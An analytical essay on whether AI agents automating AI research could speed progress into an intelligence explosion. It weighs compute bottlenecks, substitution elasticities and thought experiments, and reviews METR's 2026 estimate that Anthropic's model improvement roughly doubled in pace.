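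Whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires only that the gains from more research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

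The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per company per year, though the years they list for each company add up to only 25. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute estimates are the weakest. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments a company can run the same throughout the data, even though that number is one of the two inputs the second version is supposed to compare. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed a lot.

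The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Different definitions of an experiment probably explain much of the gap. The ratio's value wouldn't affect the elasticity if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu report that the two versions gave qualitatively similar answers in every check, but the first version was somewhat less stable than this suggests. When they calculated compute prices differently, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labour mild complements. Using only data since 2020, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements. The second version's elasticity stayed close to zero or below in all the checks, partly because of its fixed ratio. The first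 version's elasticity should also have stayed about the same when they added the size of training runs to the equation, but it didn't. This is some evidence for the second version, but both could be wrong.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Can agents make experiments cheaper?

The most important reply to the argument for a limit is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only as a means of running them. Davidson points out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to the formula double, so the pace doubles whatever the value of *r*. The ceilings in the table don't apply here because they assume that one input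 stays fixed.

A sceptic can answer that companies use the same efficiency gains to build a better frontier model rather than to keep testing models of a given ability, and then need experiments that are informative about the better model. If a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute used to train a frontier model, a company with fixed chips can run the same number of experiments however efficient its software becomes, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

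Davidson doubts this answer because it implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, and he says progress didn't slow. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for the missing experiments. This history is good evidence that companies can cope with somewhat fewer large tests per model, but much weaker evidence that a company could go 30 times faster with no extra tests.

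A company could also focus on training runs smaller than the largest it can afford. Suppose it can afford runs of 10^28 operations but has its agents perfect a method for runs of 10^25, where large tests need a thousandth of the compute. It gives up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, or about five years of software progress at 4x a year. If the smaller tests let agents progress ten times as fast, they make up the loss in six months. The plan fails if the most valuable improvements depend on scale.

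Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the answer depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They think the limited data suggest that, if so, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. They don't know whether experiments do need more, because it is unclear how well small runs can predict the largest models.

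### Can agents choose better experiments?

Agents with plenty of time could design more informative tests, stop hopeless ones earlier, come up with better ideas to test, and optimise all the code the tests use. Davidson thinks these savings make a ceiling below 10x implausible, and he doubts it is as low as 30x. He therefore puts *r* for AI research most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

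To make progress 30 times faster on the same chips, a company would have to get each unit of progress from about 3% of the compute it uses now. Several smaller savings could combine to nearly that much because they multiply. If better code, better-chosen experiments and smaller experiments each cut compute by a factor of three, together they cut it by a factor of 27.

The easiest savings to foresee are smaller than that. Stopping broken runs a quarter of the way through reduced compute by 30% in the earlier example, a factor of 1.4, and throwing out half of the bad ideas in advance reduced it by a factor of less than 1.3. The largest tests used most of the compute and were the hardest to skip. A ceiling of 30x therefore requires agents to replace most large tests with reasoning or small runs, and there is no direct evidence yet that they can.

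Better researchers might matter more than additional ones. Economic estimates of *r* measure the effect of hiring more workers, and don't cover workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was 6x. That exceeds the 5.7x ceiling that the manufacturing estimate of *r* = −0.4 gives for unlimited labour, so the guess and the estimate can't both be right for AI research.

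Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence. They also concern researchers with excellent judgement, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked. The 6x figure therefore applies to what better agents might do, not to what a thousand copies of today's agents would do.

### Can estimates from factories tell us anything?

The studies behind the usual values of *r* typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, according to Davidson. Full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Under the formula, doubling labour multiplies the pace by 1.41 if *r* is 0, by 1.40 if it is −0.2, and by 1.33 if it is −1. Unlimited labour would raise the pace without limit if *r* is 0 but only double it if *r* is −1, so researchers would have to distinguish 1.41 from 1.33 in messy data to tell which would happen. The formula may also fail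 over such a range, since nobody has tested it there.

Estimates over longer periods tend to find values of *r* closer to 0. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis for why this happens. A firm that doubles its workforce can't do much with the extra workers at first without more machines, but over the years it invents methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines. Agents that think quickly might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, so the long-run estimates might apply almost at once.

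This only works if inventing new research methods takes mostly thought. If a company has to test each new way of doing research to see whether it produces better ideas, the reorganisation needs its own experiments, and faster thinking won't shorten them. Davidson's criticism of the economic estimates is convincing, but it mostly widens the range of plausible values. Setting aside the factory data weakens the case for a ceiling of 4x without strengthening the case for one of 300x.

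Davidson also questions the formula's implication that, with a negative *r*, progress stalls if either input stalls. There are several ways to improve AI, such as better tools around a model or better data from its own attempts, and a company needs only one that takes little compute. But the gains from any one of them may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, so it can get at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce growth spurts that end when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck.

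In theory, labour could replace compute completely. Davidson credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that an unlimited number of agents could do a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, without running any experiment. This is impossible in practice because agents run on chips and would use far more compute than they saved.

Even after these replies, Davidson's estimate is fairly cautious. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software progress will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware. At the usual 4x a year, that would take more than eight years. He therefore thinks that something, often compute, will more likely than not prevent an increase that large, but a large speed-up would still be possible.

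He also argues that any *r* between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with only 1,000 times as much labour, the pace is already 32x at *r* = 0 and about 10x at *r* = −0.2.

### Are labour and compute balanced today?

All the ceilings so far assume that labour and compute have equal weights, meaning that 1% more of either would help equally today. Greenblatt objects that this balance would be an astonishing coincidence, because compute has grown much faster than labour.

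Applied to a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who is mediocre and thinks ten times slower than a normal person, the same formula with equal weights and *r* = −0.5 would imply that even billions of superhuman researchers could speed up progress by only 4x. That's absurd, because today's AI companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as that one person would. The formula also caps the gain from compute. Applied to a world with today's researchers and a single abacus, it would imply that all modern chips together could speed up AI research by only 4x.

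The ceiling depends as much on the weight as on *r*:

| Weight of labour today | Ceiling at r = −0.2 | Ceiling at r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 32x | 4x |
| 0.7 | 410x | 11x |

Greenblatt also argues from history against low values of *r*. He estimates that between 2012 and 2025 the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four, so compute per researcher grew at least 10,000-fold. If companies spend efficiently, the formula implies that the ratio of compute spending to labour spending changes in proportion to (*K*/*L*)^*r*. With *r* = −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would cut that ratio to a fortieth. If compute had started at half of the budget, its share would have fallen to about 2%. In fact companies spend heavily on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers'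 salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models.

Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values of *r* above −0.2. He still defended the assumption of balance, arguing that companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and researchers constantly ask for more compute, so both must be valuable at present. In the one-researcher world, nobody would pay for extra chips, since the researcher couldn't use the existing ones.

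The companies' behaviour in 2026 somewhat supports the view that labour is still valuable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips can't run agents and experiments at the same time, so OpenAI evidently thought the extra labour was worth more than the experiments it gave up. However, the share may have started very small, and the first agents are the most useful.

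Greenblatt's argument from history is weaker if the formula counts near-frontier experiments instead of total compute. The number of these experiments has changed far less than total compute, because frontier runs grew too. Davidson guesses that research labour grew about 100-fold over the decade, but only about tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. Even with *r* = −0.4, after a tenfold rise, 1% more labour would still raise the pace by 0.28%, down from 0.5%. This roughly fits what companies report. So the history is strong evidence against a low ceiling caused by a shortage of total compute, but it doesn't rule out one caused by a shortage of large experiments.

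### The slow corporations

A similar argument uses a thought experiment instead of a formula. Three companies each have about 10 million chip-years of compute in total but very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median employee of a leading AI company | Typical staff of a leading company that grew quickly | The world's 100 best |
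| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The normal company resembles a leading AI company in the near future. The automated company is the same company after it has replaced its staff with agents that think 50 times faster than people. A calendar year would feel like 50 years to these agents, and the chips would seem 50 times slower. The slow company is the reverse of the automated one, with fewer and weaker people who have almost no time to think between experiments.

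Most people expect the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one, and proponents of the argument guess at least ten times less. The step from the normal company to the automated one is even larger. So anyone who thinks the slow company would struggle should either expect the automated one to achieve far more than the normal one, perhaps 20 times as much, or explain why extra labour stops helping at almost exactly the level human companies have reached. Aliens who thought 50 times slower than people could use the sceptic's reasoning to conclude that human researchers can't work much faster than the aliens do.

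The sceptic's position is still consistent, but it requires believing that today's companies are close to the point where the curve flattens. Counting only headcount and time, the normal company has 250 times as much labour as the slow one, and the automated company has 2,500 times as much as the normal one. With *r* = 0, the normal company is about 16 times as fast as the slow one, and the automated company is 50 times as fast as the normal one. With *r* = −0.4 and equal weights at the normal company, the normal company is 57 times as fast as the slow one, but the automated company is only 5 times as fast as the normal one.

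Davidson, who defended that belief for the sake of argument, replied that it isn't pure coincidence, because human researchers ask for more chips and the slow aliens would not. But he thought the example was probably the strongest argument against the version that counts near-frontier experiments. Even the aliens could use extra compute, for instance by automatically testing many network designs at large scale. Evolution produced human brains in a similar way, with almost no intelligent design.

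Other critics question the comparison itself:

- The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and its methods come from a world with far fewer. It couldn't even finish a normal frontier run in a week. A company that had developed under these conditions would have highly parallel training runs and would tune them automatically, so it might do much better. But nobody knows how much better, which makes the first intuition unreliable.
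- Part of the slow company's trouble comes from hardware. A training run doesn't go 50 times faster on 50 times as many chips. Proponents say to ignore this, though one critic found that it was the main source of the intuition.
- A thousand groups working in parallel may find the same 20 insights 50 times. The critic who raised this thought that a 10x speed-up was more likely than 20x.
- The automated company has agents as good as the world's best researchers, including at noticing that they are asking the wrong question. Automation may arrive before agents have that skill.

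The first two criticisms weaken the evidence that losing labour is disastrous, and therefore the conclusion that gaining labour would help a great deal. The remaining argument is still decent evidence against a ceiling as low as 2x or 3x. It doesn't help much in choosing between 10x and 50x, because few people have useful intuitions about kinds of companies that have never existed.

### Diminishing returns to more agents

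Adding more agents might also bring diminishing returns for reasons that have little to do with chips. Lambert forecasts "lossy self-improvement" rather than recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. The recursive version, he writes, requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions. Models would become central to AI development, but repetition and waste would grow with the number of agents. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

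Lambert's main historical evidence is the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that each step in understanding intelligence is harder than the last, and he pointed to patents per thousand people, which he said had declined since the late 19th century. Patents are a crude measure of ideas, because laws and companies' filing habits change. Chan and colleagues cite better evidence from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which have all needed much more research labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress.

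But this doesn't show that AI progress would slow after automation, because the agents' labour would grow too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, in three subfields of AI, the returns to research effort have been high enough for growing labour to outpace the growing difficulty, if nothing else limits progress. Compute could be such a limit, so these estimates don't refute the argument about experiments.

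Agents working at the same time can repeat each other's work, which is a separate problem from ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this repetition with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If the parameter is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The paper leaves the full role of experiment compute to future research, so it doesn't show how repetition and limited compute combine.

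Duplicated work and fixed compute can make each other considerably worse. Suppose, as a harsh assumption, that agents duplicate so much work that ten times as many provide only 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much labour. With *r* = −0.2 and fixed compute, ten times as many agents then raise the pace by about 1.6x, compared with 2.8x if they never duplicated work. A hundred times as many raise it by 2.3x instead of 6x. The ceiling is still 32x, but the company would need an impractically large number of agents to get near it.

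A shared record of experiments might reduce duplication among agents, while running copies of one model might increase it. Lambert's claim is therefore plausible, but no one has measured how much is lost at a company with thousands of agents.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on useful parallel research as one that can change. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how strongly progress responds to more research, and how quickly better technology raises that limit. More capable agents might raise it by dividing problems up better or agreeing more quickly on what to try next. Until they did, a company at the limit would gain little from running more copies of its agents, though it could still gain from agents that think faster or choose better experiments.

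## What do measurements inside AI companies show so far?

Direct measurements matter because thought experiments and factory data can't settle how much agents speed up AI research. The most detailed ones come from Anthropic, where METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

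### What METR could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount, merged code and spending on agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so the scores are Anthropic's own.

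Anthropic reported a 1.7x acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The newer internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos brought a single step up and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue this.

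### How much faster

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4x |
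| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range below it comes from changing the assumed distribution of difficulty across the test tasks. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would give less reason to lower the estimate.

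METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the 1.9x acceleration, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than the pace measured in those years, the acceleration shrinks to about 1.5x.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. According to Bot Mutiny, this includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who had seen that evidence did not all agree with the judgement. The public figures are good evidence that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, but weaker evidence that the pace has doubled.

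### Why the scores may mislead

METR limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) reports that METR contrasts these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and where the acceleration may be smaller or absent. Such a gap would be unsurprising, because companies can train models directly on graded tasks, and agents have so far been much weaker at judging which experiments are worth running.

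Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Once several models get nearly everything right, only the hardest tasks can distinguish them, so the index depends heavily on assumptions about how hard those tasks are. This is probably one reason METR's alternative analyses vary so widely.

AECI could also understate progress. METR saw evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

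### Where the acceleration came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is a guess.

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share either. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they try far more with AI.

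AI has helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. METR found that AI on its own couldn't yet achieve much on the parts of training that matter most, but researchers had seen "signs of life" that this could soon change. METR didn't publish separate figures for each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data.

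METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if it is right, research could still hit a ceiling at 10 times its earlier speed, because a company working only two or three times as fast as before wouldn't have reached that ceiling.

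### Self-reports of a twelvefold speed-up

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

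People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In another May publication, METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast but increasing the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12x gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 6x to 8x. But Anthropic's researchers may differ a lot from the survey's participants.

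Even a true 12x gain could speed up the whole process by much less. In the earlier example, an idea takes 40 weeks to reach a model, and 18 of those weeks are human work. Making that work 12 times as fast cuts the total to 23.5 weeks, so the whole process is only 1.7 times as fast.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from overall progress to how much AI has sped up researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

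1. *From overall progress to software progress.* Training compute is still growing at about its old rate, so the compute multipliers have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose training compute and software each used to grow 4x a year, so that effective compute grew 16x. Doubling the pace means growth of 16 × 16, or 256x. Chips still supply only 4x of that, so software has to supply 64x, which is 4 × 4 × 4 and therefore three times the old pace. If software had supplied two-thirds of past progress instead of half, the answer would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses 2.5x to 3x, and then widens the range to 2x to 3x because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.
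2. *From software progress to labour.* Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4x to 9x.
3. *Harder ideas.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but they are still growing at about their old rates, so the help from AI has to keep increasing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10x.

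An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the third step is. Suppose ideas get harder to find so quickly that a company has to double its research input every year to maintain the normal pace. Maintaining 2.5 times that pace would take 2.5 doublings a year, but ordinary growth supplies only one. The labour uplift would therefore have to rise from 6.3x to about 10x after three months and about 18x after six months.

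Cotra defines a 10x uplift as researchers getting ten days of work done, including thinking, reading and talking, for every day that passes. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people can't divide the work perfectly. Ryan Greenblatt uses a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. At the time, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even a 4x uplift.

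Cotra notes that her 10x estimate is surprisingly close to the staff's 12x, though she calls her own figure very uncertain. The match adds little evidence, since METR had good reasons to distrust the polls and her estimate could easily have come out at 4x or 18x. The most doubtful assumption, made in the second step, is that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

### Did experiment compute grow too?

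On November 28, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenged that assumption and METR's 80% figure. The post uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable. At a constant price per chip, the best response is to increase experiment compute *K*-fold as well. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. If *K* is 3, the extra labour makes progress 1.83 times as fast and the extra chips make it 1.64 times as fast, which together make it 3 times as fast.

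On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and chips for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (55% of METR's 80%), 36% to compute, and 20% to other causes.

The two arguments use nearly the same formula but imply very different gains for researchers. The next table gives the labour uplift each set of assumptions requires, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

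| Assumptions | Software 2x as fast | 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: equal weights, experiment compute on its old trend | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| Greenblatt's weights, experiment compute on its old trend | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| Equal weights and a 4x ceiling (*r* = −0.5), experiment compute on its old trend | 5.8x | 14x | 42x |
| Tadepalli: experiment compute grows as much as labour | 2x | 2.5x | 3x |

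The 42x is far more than even the staff claim. So if software progress at Anthropic is three times as fast, either the ceiling is well above 4x or the company has put many more chips into experiments. Kwa calculated from the growth in merged code that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. An uplift of that size would fit nearly every row of the table.

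METR's statements about compute are compatible with Tadepalli's argument. METR ruled out faster growth of *training* compute, but not of experiment compute. It also foresaw no shortage of experiment compute, as one would expect if Anthropic could keep adding chips. Researchers' comments also fit the argument. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas", and another said the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code.

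Tadepalli considers several ways to get back to METR's 80%:

- *Extra chips might get expensive quickly*, since Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and customers. AI's share reaches 80% if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5x each time experiment compute doubles. At that price, a company with ten times as much labour would only about double its experiment compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises 4x with each doubling.
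- *Anthropic might have moved chips too slowly.* It would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that depends so much on allocating compute well.
- *Labour might matter far more than compute*, with weights of 90% and 10%. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that staff cost AI companies less than research compute does, which would be odd if staff contributed nine times as much.

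The 80% in the first case is AI's share of the acceleration that labour and compute produce together. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, as in the 44/36/20 split, AI's share of the total would be about 64%. A marginal cost that rises steeply enough could therefore justify most of METR's figure, but not all.

Tadepalli predicts what a sensible company would do but doesn't measure what Anthropic did. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it uses for experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway. Todd found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10x a year, so it could probably afford many more chips, but serving more customers also takes chips.

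METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought experiment chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was a cause of the whole gain. But a company that couldn't get the chips wouldn't get the whole gain. With a labour uplift of 3x and no additional experiment compute, software would progress 1.8 times as fast. If software supplied half of past progress, overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli therefore thinks that limiting research compute would be an effective way to regulate AI development. This argument is convincing even if the exact split is wrong.

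### What Anthropic says

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. The public version of its August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

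A factor of 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

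METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

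Both conditions are open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, whereas the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate. And if Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration came from extra compute, though Anthropic might reply that AI was the reason for adding it.

On the day METR published its report, Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. In the same statement, reprinted by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

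### A sceptic's reading

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

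Naam published his essay in late September, six weeks before METR's report, and argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's figures weaken that argument somewhat, since they include unreleased models that he couldn't have known about. But a doubled pace isn't a runaway one, and it challenges his estimate of the feedback much less. He argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, which is also Cotra's third step. In the invented example above, the labour uplift must nearly triple within six months to hold progress at 2.5 times its old rate. Cotra and Naam therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will improve quickly enough to sustain that growth in uplift.

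### Shorter delays, more ideas or higher scores?

The best-supported finding is that scores are rising faster, subject to the reservations about messy tasks and the slow baseline. There is also reasonable evidence that researchers are testing more ideas. METR's interviews suggest they are, and the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest recorded level in August. But neither company has published how many of those experiments led to improvements that went into a model.

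There is little direct evidence that ideas now reach models sooner. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, so a new idea may not have to wait long for the next run. A short wait would only help ideas that are ready in time and suit the run, and the three runs may have differed a lot in size.

Shortening the delay between an idea and its use in a model can also look like faster research for a while. Suppose a company cuts that delay from twelve months to three over a year. Its models gain 21 months' worth of software improvements that year, so software seems to progress 1.75 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress, overall progress seems about 1.4 times as fast. After that year, the pace falls back to normal.

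That could explain the low end of METR's range, but not a true doubling. According to Brinsa, the scores of Anthropic's latest unreleased models fit a lasting rise in the growth rate better than a single jump. So shorter delays probably explain at most part of the acceleration, and more or better ideas explain the rest, but one year of benchmark scores can't reliably separate the two causes.

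## Would faster research produce a jump or a steeper slope?

A company can improve its methods every day, but users see the improvements only when it releases a new model. The gain from one model to the next is:

step size = rate of progress × time between models

The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a company that finishes a model every three months gains 3.75 points with each one. If research agents double the pace, each model gains 7.5 points, unless the company also halves the time between models.

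| Pace | Model every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 30 points a year | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 45 points a year | 22.5 | 11.25 | 5.6 |
| 150 points a year | 75 | 37.5 | 18.75 |

Recent steps have sometimes been much smaller. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A company that made 15-point steps would achieve nearly all of that 16-point gain in one release.

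Agents speed up coding and testing more than they shorten training runs, so the pace of progress will probably rise by a larger factor than the time between models falls. At the 1.9x pace that METR measured at Anthropic, a company would need a new model about every seven weeks instead of every three months to keep the capability gain between models the same. That gain can therefore grow even if no single discovery is unusually large.

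Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time an improvement takes to produce better research the *generation time*. Suppose each generation adds 10 points, and the generation time halves from 12 months to 6, then 3, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 24 months. That can't happen, and Ord expects such a period to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. Suppose instead that the generation time stays at three months while the gains double from 4 points to 8, 16 and 32. Progress would keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite, and it would arrive in larger and larger steps. Ord warns that larger steps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful models.

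### What it takes to keep accelerating

Automation could raise the pace of progress once, or it could start a software intelligence explosion, in which the pace keeps rising without more chips. The outcome depends on whether better software adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

Economists compare these two effects using the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (This is different from the *r* in the formula for compute ceilings.) Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many agents, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, so the next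 doubling takes longer.

In Forethought's 2025 report on the question, Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Estimates of the time in which efficiency doubled varied a lot:

- 16 months for training image-recognition systems;
- about 8 months for training language models, with an interval of 5 to 14 months;
- about 3.6 months for running language models of equal performance, which partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins;
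- 25 days for the video game Dota.

They settled on about six months for language models and concluded that software probably improved faster than research effort grew. Tadepalli's paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their range for *r* as 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument doesn't need discontinuous jumps, because ordinary improvements are enough if they feed back into research.

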